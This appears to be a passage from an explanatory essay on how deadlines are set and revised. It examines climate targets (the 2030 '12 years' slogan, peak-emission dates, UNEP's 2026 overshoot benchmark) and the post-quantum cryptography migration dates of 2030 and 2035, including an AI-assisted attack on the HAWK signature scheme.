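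The phrase "twelve years" left out the probabilities attached to either finding it could have come from. The emissions milestone belonged to pathways with between a one-in-two and a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, as Allen pointed out, so a world that met the deadline might still have had an even chance of exceeding the limit. The other possible source was the range of years in which warming was "likely" to cross 1.5 °C, which began in 2030. If the third of the probability outside that range is split evenly between its two ends, the chance of crossing by 2030 was about one in six. A cautious planner could have good reasons to set a deadline at that level of risk, but nobody who repeated the number said that they had chosen it on that basis.

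The slogan also drew attention to the less important of the report's two target dates. Drew Shindell, a lead author of its chapter on cutting emissions, told Inside Climate News that mid-century mattered more, and that the world needed a good start in the 2020s to reach net zero at a reasonable cost.

### The case against the deadline

Critics object most often that nothing in particular happens in 2030. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Inside Climate News that no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" between a habitable climate and an uninhabitable one. The 2018 report supports him on most kinds of damage. It rates the risk from extreme weather as rising from moderate to high between 1 °C and 1.5 °C, and the risk to unique ecosystems as rising from high to very high between 1.5 °C and 2 °C. It projects that coral reefs will decline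 by a further 70 to 90% even at 1.5 °C, and by more than 99% at 2 °C.

Some parts of the climate may have real thresholds, though. Allen and colleagues reported with medium confidence that warming of around 1.5 to 2 °C could trigger irreversible loss of Greenland's ice or instability in Antarctica's, which would raise sea level by several metres over hundreds or thousands of years. Swain raised this possibility himself and concluded that twelve years might be too generous. An unknown threshold is a strong reason to stop warming early, but it doesn't single out a year, because the ice responds to temperature and nobody knows what temperature would trigger these changes.

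Asayama and colleagues make the more political argument that a tight deadline tempts governments to extend it. The simplest way is to allow an overshoot. A government can define the budget as running out either when warming first passes 1.5 °C or when it returns to 1.5 °C decades later, and the second definition gives it more time without cutting emissions. A riskier way is solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to hold temperatures down. This would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the world would have to keep doing it until someone removed the gas. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing, and cite psychological research in which people short of time borrowed too much of it.

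This is more a prediction than a finding, but governments have loosened other dated goals. Herr mentions the United Nations' promise to halve extreme poverty by 2015. According to the anthropologist Jason Hickel, the UN met it partly by moving the starting year back from 2000 to 1990 and changing the definition of poverty. In climate policy, official language now includes overshoot. The UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5 °C "inevitable" in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That doesn't prove the prediction, because emissions stayed high and would have put the limit out of reach whether or not anyone had named 2030.

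Asayama and colleagues also fear how emergency declarations could be used. The British parliament and many cities and universities declared climate emergencies in the months after the report. Such a declaration doesn't specify what to do, and others could use it to justify solar geoengineering or authoritarian government. They present this as the worst case and give no example of it. They also argue that a countdown reduces success to hitting a number and draws attention away from questions of justice. This related concern is easier to believe because it doesn't assume anyone is acting in bad faith.

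The last objection is that people will stop trusting climate science when 2030 passes and the world has not ended. Allen wrote that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, and asked what they would think when they discovered this. In *The Green New Deal* he imagined opponents mocking the IPCC if warming in 2030 was still only about 1.25 °C.

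That particular embarrassment now looks very unlikely, since warming had already passed 1.25 °C by 2025 and the central estimate for reaching 1.5 °C is around 2030. The version of the slogan that treated 2030 as the crossing date was a selective reading of the evidence in 2018, but it has turned out to be a good forecast. Allen's broader worry is still valid, because the slogan led people to expect a catastrophe, and to many of them a world at 1.5 °C will look much like the world at 1.4 °C. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether disappointed expectations reduce trust.

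Allen was also concerned that people who believe the deadline and then miss it may conclude that cutting emissions has failed and that only geoengineering is left. He told Herr that it is always possible to cut emissions further. Glen Peters of the CICERO climate research centre in Oslo told Inside Climate News that the world had already missed the deadline, because it should have started decades ago.

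### What speaks for 2030

Asayama and colleagues are right that the deadline is artificial, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the temperature limit behind it is artificial in the same sense. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues described 2 °C as a political decision informed by science, and that description fits 1.5 °C at least as well. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure because of rising seas, and governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement as something to pursue while holding warming "well below" 2 °C. Asayama and colleagues say it seemed at the time more a rhetorical aspiration than a target. The IPCC assessed what 1.5 °C would mean only after the agreement, so Live Science has the order wrong when it calls the figure a target set by scientists.

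Scientists gave the choice of 1.5 °C more support after governments had made it. The 2018 report found lower risks at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C for almost everything it examined, though it did not find that 1.5 °C was safe.

Even if governments choose the temperature limit, scientists can work out what it requires. For roughly even odds of staying within 1.5 °C, with little reliance on removing carbon dioxide later, emissions have to fall by around half by 2030. The climate scientist Michael Mann, then at Pennsylvania State University, defended the date in this sense, telling Inside Climate News that the science behind it was clear and that the trouble came from people who turned a schedule for cutting emissions into a threshold for disaster. The critics mostly object to the idea of a threshold, so a person can accept everything Swain says about cliff edges and still hold a government to a 45%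 cut.

The stronger argument for 2030 is that a 2050 target alone can hide delay. Suppose two worlds both emit 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018 and reach zero in 2050. In the first, emissions fall in a straight line and total 672 billion tonnes. In the second, they stay level until 2040, then fall to zero over ten years, and total 1,134 billion tonnes. The extra 462 billion tonnes would cause about 0.2 °C more warming, and the report warned that removing enough carbon dioxide to reverse an overshoot of that size might not be achievable. The two worlds have the same emissions in 2050, but by 2030 emissions have fallen by more than a third in the first and not at all in the second.

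A check of this kind was possible even in 2018. Allen and colleagues found that countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement would lead to emissions of between 52 and 58 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, with each gas weighted by its warming effect. In half of the pathways with little or no overshoot, emissions that year were between 25 and 30 billion tonnes. The pledges therefore allowed about twice as much as those pathways, and governments could no longer claim that distant net-zero promises made up for the excess. The report also listed the practical consequences of delay, including new power stations and factories that would either keep emitting for decades or have to close early.

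A further defence of campaigners is that their job differs from that of scientists. Wollenberg told Live Science that an accurate account of the trade-offs between cutting 4% a year now and 7% a year later would not move the public, and that she blamed politicians who did nothing more than she blamed those who simplified. Pidcock, despite her reservations, found it hard to argue that the slogan had not worked, given the protests that followed. But the report itself, a hot summer and Greta Thunberg's school strike all came in the same few months, so it is hard to tell from the timing alone how much the number contributed.

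Allen proposed a way to keep up the pressure to cut emissions without naming a year. The United States emitted a little over 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and warming was 1.0 °C. Congress could require the country to cut annual emissions by 1 billion tonnes for every further 0.1 °C of warming, so that emissions would reach zero as warming reached 1.5 °C. This is a trigger, like the water level at Southend. It can't be misread as predicting the end of the world in 2030, and faster warming automatically requires faster cuts.

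The rule would have required the United States to eliminate about 3.7 billion of its 5 billion tonnes by 2025, when warming reached 1.37 °C by the estimate of Forster and colleagues. Roughly a quarter of that obligation would have come from scientists revising their estimate of past warming, and the country's power companies would have had no way to plan for it. A fixed year is cruder, but everyone knows it in advance.

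## When the 2020 and 2025 dates for peak emissions passed

In 2017 a group of prominent climate figures wrote that global emissions had to start falling by 2020. In 2022 the IPCC wrote that in its 1.5 °C pathways, emissions peaked before 2025. Emissions in 2025 were almost the same as in 2024. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began measuring progress against a new pathway, which starts in 2025 and in which warming exceeds 1.5 °C before coming back down.

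### The 2020 turning point

In April 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, launched Mission 2020, a campaign that called 2020 the "climate turning point". The World Economic Forum (2017) described 2020 as the last moment when people could still reverse the damage. Figueres, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2017) made the argument more carefully in *Three years to safeguard our climate*, published in *Nature* that June, shortly before a summit of the G20 group of large economies. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, and that this reason for choosing 2020 had "more to do with physics than politics".

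The physical case for the 2020 date rested on a carbon budget. Skeptical Science's *Three years to safeguard our climate*, which reprints much of the essay, gives the budget as 150 to 1,050 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. People were then emitting 41 billion tonnes a year. The range was wide because it covered two temperature limits, 1.5 °C and "well below 2 °C", and several methods of calculation. The table shows how much time each budget leaves to reach zero emissions if emissions stay level from 2017 until cuts begin and then fall in a straight line.

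| Budget in 2017, billion tonnes | Years left at 41 a year | Time to reach zero, cuts from 2020 | Time to reach zero, cuts from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 | 1 year | budget already spent |
| 600 (midpoint) | 15 | 23 years | 13 years |
| 1,050 | 26 | 45 years | 35 years |

Starting in 2020 was already too late for the smallest budget, although starting in 2025 would have been early enough for the largest. The midpoint supports starting around 2020, but it would support 2019 or 2022 nearly as well. The political calendar favored 2020 specifically, because governments had agreed in Paris to submit new or updated pledges by then. *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which Schellnhuber directed, called action by that year "necessary, but clearly not sufficient".

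Figueres and colleagues also set milestones for 2020 in six sectors, which made their date unusually easy to check. Jesse Reynolds, a fellow in environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked the milestones in June 2020 in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*. He found that the world had met none of the specific milestones and was not on track to meet any. Renewables were supposed to supply 30% of the world's electricity and had reached 26.4% in 2019. Electric cars were supposed to make up 15% of new sales and had reached 2.6%. Climate finance was $546 billion in 2018, against a goal of $1 trillion a year.

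Emissions fell in 2020 because the coronavirus pandemic shut down much of the world economy. By mid-June they had risen back to within 5% of the 2019 average. The world therefore met the headline target without making the changes that were supposed to bring it about.

Reynolds noticed that the wording left room for this outcome. The essay said "almost unattainable", not "unattainable", and attached no direct consequence to missing a milestone. He thought advocates would probably "move the goalposts by extending the deadline", and that opponents would use this against them.

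### "At the latest before 2025"

The 2025 date came from a description of model runs. In the 2022 summary of its report on cutting emissions, the IPCC wrote that global greenhouse gas emissions peak "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025" in modelled pathways with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C with no or limited overshoot, and in pathways that assume immediate action and have a better than two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 2 °C.

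Most news outlets concluded that emissions could rise for another three years. Twelve days after the report came out, the BBC's McGrath reported in *Climate change* that scientists who had worked on it considered this a misreading and believed emissions had to fall at once. The full article, available as The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change*, attributes the confusion to how the models work, when the report appeared and how governments approved it.

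The models calculate emissions only every few years, typically for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Suppose a run gives 55 billion tonnes in 2020, 43 billion in 2025 and 31 billion in 2030. Its highest value is in 2020, but it has no figures for 2021 to 2024, so the exact peak year is unknown. The IPCC's table therefore lists the peak as "2020–2025". Emissions in such a run are already well below their 2020 level by 2025, the end of that interval. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London, an IPCC lead author, told the BBC that every scenario in line with 1.5 °C or 2 °C has lower emissions in 2025 than in 2020.

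The pathways also assumed that serious action began after 2020. That date was still in the future when research groups ran most of the models, but the pandemic delayed the report by about a year. By the time it was published in April 2022, the assumed starting point had passed and emissions had not followed the pathways.

Governments then had to approve the summary line by line. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022), delegates had agreed on only 3% of the text halfway through the two-week session, and it ran two and a half days over. Edward Byers, a contributing author, told the BBC that the headline could not say emissions should already have peaked, because IPCC text must avoid prescribing policy. Delegates and scientists argued at length over the words "now" and "immediately". Some objected that "immediately" would mean nothing to someone reading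 the report years later, but Byers thought it would have been the best word.

Misreading 2025 as a target year for peak emissions would have made warming harder to limit. In the middle 1.5 °C pathway, emissions fall from 55 billion tonnes in 2019 to 31 billion in 2030, a cut of 43% (range 34 to 60%). Spread evenly over the 2020s, that cut is 2.4 billion tonnes a year. If emissions stay at 55 billion until 2025, they must then fall by 4.8 billion tonnes a year, and the world still emits 60 billion tonnes more over the decade. Kaisa Kosonen of Greenpeace warned that if people started chasing a 2025 peak as a benchmark, "we don't have a chance".

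The peak year was a poor benchmark even when people read it correctly, because pathways with very different outcomes had the same peak year. The IPCC's table gives 2020–2025 as the typical peak for pathways that stay close to 1.5 °C (with a typical emissions cut of 43% by 2030), pathways that pass it by a wide margin and come back (23%), and pathways in which countries do no more than their existing pledges until 2030 (5%). To judge whether the world was on course for 1.5 °C, governments needed the size of the cut rather than the peak year in the headline sentence.

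Glen Peters, another lead author, called the choice of wording unfortunate. The wording made the pathways look more lenient than they were, and to some readers also less credible. Inside Climate News' *One Last Climate Warning in New IPCC Report*, for example, took 2025 as the year by which emissions could peak and called believing this an "unrealistic leap of faith".

It is still unclear whether emissions have peaked. UNEP puts the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion, which is about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. Fossil carbon dioxide rose, while emissions from land use fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because there were fewer wildfires. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP concludes that it is uncertain whether total emissions rose or fell that year. If later data confirm the small fall and emissions keep declining, 2024 will have been the peak year. The world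 would then have met the literal wording of the IPCC's statement, even though emissions would be far from the pathways it described.

### Starting again from 2025

UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts a temperature limit requires. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints much of the summary of the October 2026 edition, in which UNEP concludes that warming is now bound to exceed 1.5 °C by more than 0.1 °C. That rules out every pathway with little or no overshoot.

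UNEP now measures the gap against what it calls the lowest possible 1.5 °C overshoot scenario, in which strict cuts begin from 2025. Warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century, and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C or below by 2100. The cuts below are relative to 2025, with the range across pathways in brackets.

| Year | Cut for lowest 1.5 °C overshoot | Cut for staying below 2 °C | Cut if countries fully carry out their new pledges |
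|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% (15–36) | 11% (0–23) | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% (30–60) | 24% (9–51) | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% (60–76) | 37% (26–73) | – |

The pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut that the overshoot pathway requires by 2035. They also fall short of the central figure for 2 °C. Many countries are not on course to meet even these pledges, and UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100.

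To bring the temperature back down after an overshoot, people would have to take roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air this century and store it permanently. That is more than seven years of emissions at today's rate, and UNEP says it is uncertain whether anyone can do this. Removal currently plays a tiny part in climate policy, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and many activists oppose it because they want governments to phase out fossil fuels instead.

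The change of benchmark made the gap look smaller. In 2035, emissions under the pledges would be 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway, but 25 billion above the one UNEP used the year before, which assumed that cuts had started in 2020. Warming in the older pathways peaked at about 1.6 °C. Rogelj (2026), a lead author of the UNEP report, wrote that the smaller gap is "NOT a sign of progress" and that the benchmark had worsened.

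### An honest update or a moved goal

The restart can be defended on the ground that the old pathway had become impossible. In a separate report on overshoot in September 2026, UNEP found that the world could stay within its remaining carbon budget only if carbon dioxide emissions fell steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031, according to Health Policy Watch. A pathway in which emissions began falling in 2020 is no use to a minister drafting a pledge for 2035, so the modellers had good reason to start from current conditions. According to the *Supplementary Information* for the new scenarios, they checked each one against actual energy use and emissions up to 2025, in most cases allowing a difference of up to 25%. They also limited how fast wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage could grow in the near term, based on current trends and planned projects.

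UNEP also disclosed the change. It said the old goal could no longer be met, published the gap on both benchmarks and reported the extra warming that would result. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had kept the old benchmark, a 55% cut from 2019 levels by 2035, but had prepared readers for the change by including a pathway that overshot by about 0.3 °C. The restart did not make the task easier, because emissions now have to fall by an average of 5.7% a year until 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 under the previous benchmark.

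The target is still 1.5 °C, but its meaning has changed. In 2022 the IPCC used the category "high overshoot" for pathways that passed 1.5 °C by more than 0.1 °C and later returned to it, with a typical peak of 1.7 °C. That peak is a central estimate, whereas UNEP's peak has a 66% chance of holding, so UNEP's new pathway is slightly cooler than a direct comparison suggests. At the approval session, Antigua and Barbuda asked the IPCC to remove the 1.5 °C label from high-overshoot pathways because they spend decades well above that level. Four years later, a pathway of this kind is the official benchmark for 1.5 °C. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, told journalists that 1.5 °C "is still the goal" but that the world must now approach it "from above". The UN information centre UNRIC called the same goal "no longer viable" in the headline of *Climate* (2026), its summary of the October report.

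The new benchmark also has a flaw that the old one lacked, which is that modellers can replace it whenever countries miss it. UNEP defines it as the lowest overshoot still available, and modellers can always calculate another one from a later start. The goal can therefore get weaker every few years without countries ever being judged to have failed. This is close to what the 2019 critics of climate deadlines predicted, that governments would use overshoot to give themselves more time.

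Other critics dispute whether the pathway is the lowest possible. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics argued that the fastest possible cuts could bring warming well below 1.5 °C by 2100, and that UNEP's September report had sidelined the studies showing this. Estimates of the fastest possible cuts depend on the limits modellers set on how fast technologies can spread, and those limits are partly a judgment. Dyke (2026), in *Overshoot should mark the end of the road for supposed 'policy relevance'*, objected that the September report did not explain how the world had reached this point or name the banks that finance fossil fuels. This omission matters when the baseline is reset, because a new baseline also draws attention away from those responsible for the earlier delay.

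The new edition also repeats the timing problem of 2022. Its pathway begins in 2025, but UNEP published the edition in October 2026. An 18% cut between 2025 and 2030 requires emissions to fall by 3.9% a year. If emissions in 2026 are level with 2025, they must fall by 4.8% a year over the remaining four years.

On balance, moving the starting year was an honest correction, and UNEP was open about the consequences, but the goal has also changed. In 2018 scientists described what it would take to keep warming at about 1.5 °C. The benchmark is now an even chance of returning to that level in 2100 after roughly 65 to 70 years above it. It would be clearer to call this a limit of 1.8 °C with a plan to return to 1.5 °C. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also revised their dates when new evidence arrived, but they made the dates earlier and the limits tighter.

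If the start date is moved again, the pathway may no longer qualify as a 1.5 °C pathway. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level raises peak warming by about 0.1 °C, so a pathway that began in 2030 would peak at 1.8 to 1.9 °C. According to Eos, UNEP's September report found that warming must not exceed 1.8 °C if it is to return to 1.5 °C.

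## Replacing encryption by 2030 and 2035, before quantum computers can break it

Most secure connections on the internet start with public-key cryptography. It lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key and prove their identities with digital signatures. Both tasks rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), recovering the primes from a 2,048-bit product would take an ordinary computer about 2¹¹² operations, which is too many to be feasible.

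Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a computer could efficiently find the prime factors of large numbers. His method would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. Nobody has yet shown a quantum computer nearly large enough to do this, but White House budget director Russell Vought wrote that one may appear "in the coming decade" in a 2026 memo to federal agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

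Encrypted data is already at risk, because attackers can copy it now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. Digital signatures are safer for now, because forging one requires such a computer.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca drew the consequence for planning. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015), he argued that systems holding long-term secrets must change their encryption well before anyone builds the machine. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, a page by a security company, gives his rule. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration takes, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

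*x* + *y* > *z*.

This is the latest-start calculation with the secrecy period added to the lead time.

Suppose a hospital starts replacing its encryption at the beginning of 2027 and takes eight years (*y*). Its records must stay secret for ten years (*x*), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives at the beginning of 2037, ten years after the hospital starts (*z*). Then *x* + *y* is 18, which is eight more than *z*. The last records sent under the old encryption, at the end of 2034, should stay secret until the end of 2044, but anyone who copied them can read them eight years too early. To prevent this, the hospital would have had to start in 2019 and finish by the beginning of 2027. For signatures that only have to hold at the moment someone checks them, *x* is close to zero, and the hospital could start as late as 2029.

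The inequality treats *z* as a single number, but Mosca gave probabilities. In April 2015, he put the chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key method at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. As 2026 ends, nobody has publicly done so, which was the more likely outcome under his forecast.

### The official dates

The US goal of 2035 comes from a national security memorandum of May 2022, which told the government to reduce "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035", as quoted on the web page *NIST's Roadmap*. "Feasible" refers to what agencies can manage, not to when a quantum computer that can break encryption will arrive.

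The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's encryption standards, built its plan around the same year. Its draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed deprecating the weaker of today's public-key methods after 2030 and disallowing all those vulnerable to quantum computers after 2035. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, a deprecated method is discouraged but still permitted with restrictions, while a disallowed one is no longer approved.

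The 2030 step is based on the threat from ordinary computers. It applies to methods with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, which NIST's older advice on key lengths already planned to retire around 2030. Elliptic curves with 256-bit keys have 128 bits of security, so the draft keeps them fully acceptable until 2035. A schedule based on the quantum threat would have retired the curves first, because they are easier for a quantum computer to break. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million qubits could break such a curve in minutes. Breaking RSA-2048 on comparable hardware would take about twice as many qubits and several days.

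The jump from acceptable to disallowed also puzzled some readers of the draft. In the mailing-list discussion that began with Moody (2024), *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Mike Gardiner found it odd that people could use a method as normal until a few months before it was banned, and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033.

In 2025, Britain and the European Union each published staged target dates ending in 2035. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to find their vulnerable systems and draw up a plan by 2028, move the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. It described the migration as a mass technology change that would take years. The EU's member states agreed to begin their national plans by the end of 2026, to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and to move as many other systems as feasible by 2035.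 The EU said it put some uses first because attackers can store data now and decrypt it later.

### Dates brought forward in 2026

In spring 2026, Google set itself a 2029 deadline for the whole migration. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, it cited progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and lower estimates of the resources needed to break RSA. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline to 2029 in April, mainly because of two new estimates of how small a code-breaking quantum computer could be. It said such a machine would arrive significantly earlier than the usual forecasts of 2035 or later.

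The US government followed in June with a White House executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It requires agencies to protect their most valuable and sensitive systems with the new methods for agreeing keys by the end of 2030 and the new signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a rule requiring contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. A day later, the Department of War set the same two years for its own systems. The order mentions the danger that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later, but it gives no estimate of when they could decrypt it.

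Vought's memo, which carries out the order, repeats the 2022 phrase almost word for word but changes the year. Agencies must now remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. The remaining systems still have until 2035, depending on the risk and what suppliers can sell by then. The government has brought the most important part of the work forward by four or five years.

The White House and the companies also disagree about what is most urgent. The executive order puts key agreement first, because that is where stored data is exposed. Google now gives priority to signatures, which Cloudflare takes as a sign that Google is worried about a machine as early as 2030, though Google did not name an arrival year. Each priority makes sense for those who set it. Cloudflare had offered the new encryption for all websites since 2022, and it already protected over 65% of the human traffic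 Cloudflare handled, so most of the company's remaining work was on signatures. Many agencies have yet to finish upgrading either key agreement or signatures.

### How large a machine has to be

The estimates that worried Google and Cloudflare are theoretical. Real qubits make errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. In 2019, the standard estimate was that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. It kept the same hardware assumptions, including one error per 1,000 operations and connections only between neighbouring qubits.

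1. At its busiest, the calculation needs 1,409 logical qubits. The 2019 design needed about 6,190. The saving comes from working approximately, with small remainders, in place of full 2,048-bit numbers.
2. Of these, 1,280 are mostly idle. A denser way of storing them uses 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400 in total.
3. The rest are in active use. Gidney counts 131 of them, two more than his own total implies, at 1,352 physical qubits each, or 177,112.
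4. The area where the operations happen takes another 170,352.

The total is 897,864 qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million to leave some slack. One run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs, so it takes around five days.

Several teams published designs for smaller machines in 2026, but most changed the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) has the same error rate as Gidney's design but uses more efficient error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), by the company Oratomic, uses atoms that lasers can move around, which makes such codes easier to implement. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, uses superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two kinds of error. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) is the exception, because its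 main result uses Gidney's hardware model.

| Published | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting, neighbouring connections | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Same | under 1 million | under a week |
| February 2026 | More efficient codes | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| March 2026 | Movable atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
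| November 2026 | Same as 2019 and 2025 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

On unchanged assumptions, the required machine shrank twentyfold between 2019 and 2025 and has since become faster but not much smaller. Gidney had said that he saw no way to shrink it by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions. The lower figures depend on hardware that nobody has built. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) noted that nobody had demonstrated even the most basic operations with the more efficient codes. The cat-qubit design assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a particular kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubit goes only an hour without that error, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. Pappalardo and several co-authors work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits.

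Existing machines are much smaller than any of these designs. The best had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits in 2026, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies. Researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, but have run error-corrected calculations on only about 500.

Estimating when a quantum computer could break encryption requires a growth rate as well as a machine size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest machines have 1,100 qubits in 2026 and that this number doubles every year. It would reach 100,000 around 2033, one million around 2036 and 20 million around 2040, so the twentyfold saving from 20 million to one million brings the date forward by about four years. If the number doubled every two years instead, it would not reach one million until about 2046, ten years later. The error rate also matters, because a million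 qubits with too many errors could not break the encryption.

The public evidence may become less useful as quantum computers get closer to breaking encryption. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, and instead published a mathematical proof that the circuits exist. Cloudflare says Oratomic also left out crucial details. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning that experts would at some point stop publishing such estimates.

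### When experts expect it

The longest-running survey of specialists, the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, collected estimates from 26 experts. On average, they put the chance of a machine that can break current encryption at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within 15. The low and high figures come from cautious and generous readings of the probability bands the experts chose.

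The experts' estimates vary widely around these averages. Half put the ten-year chance at roughly 50% or more, and six put it above 70%, according to Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*. The estimates have also risen. The cautious reading of the 15-year chance was about 33% in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* and is now 51%.

Mosca, one of the survey's two authors, runs evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) declares this interest. It does not make the experts' answers wrong, but Mosca chose the experts while having a commercial interest in the subject. The survey is also slightly out of date. A review on PostQuantum.com, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), gives the survey report's date as 9 March 2026, so the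 experts answered before the estimates that made Cloudflare change its plans.

A later forecast has a similarly wide range. In May, Project Eleven (2026), a company working on quantum security for cryptocurrencies, gave 2033 as its baseline, with 2030 and 2042 as its early and late scenarios.

### When a replacement fails

Mosca's inequality assumes that the new encryption is safe. An AI system found an attack showing that one of the candidates, a signature method called HAWK, is weaker than its designers had hoped. On 14 May 2026, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other methods to the third round of a competition for additional signatures (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

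HAWK's security rests on lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions. HAWK disguises a well-known lattice, and an attacker has to recognise the original shape. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make this easier, but had not established whether an attacker could find one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, had found such a symmetry. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in lattices.

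The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers had known of the attack since June. They withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the consultancy Qtonic Quantum (2026).

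Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attempts by people had come very close to finding the attack, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. An attack found without AI also broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, in an hour on a laptop.

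HAWK's withdrawal did not delay the official dates, because nobody had deployed HAWK and agencies are migrating to other methods. Anthropic said the attack does not affect those methods, although the main ones also use lattices. Researchers could still find a serious weakness in a method after everyone has adopted it. Organisations would then have to migrate again, and *y* would start from zero. The size of quantum computers gives some warning of when they might break encryption, but such a weakness in HAWK emerged by July, after it had passed NIST's review in May.

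With two precautions, an organisation can migrate before AI systems have tested the replacements more thoroughly and lose little security even if a replacement later fails. The first is to use the old and new methods together, so that an attacker must break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend this during the transition, and Vought allows it, though he calls it an intricate and expensive stopgap. The second, which Vought tells agencies to take, is to build systems in which they can swap one method for another without rewriting the software.

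### Physics or migration time

The final date of 2035 is based more on how long the migration will take than on forecasts of when a quantum computer could break current encryption. When the US government chose the date in 2022, the standard estimate was that breaking it would take 20 million qubits. That estimate has since fallen by a factor of 20, and experts now think such a machine is more likely, but the date for the last systems is still 2035. If the date had been based mainly on forecasts, it should have changed in response to at least some of this news.

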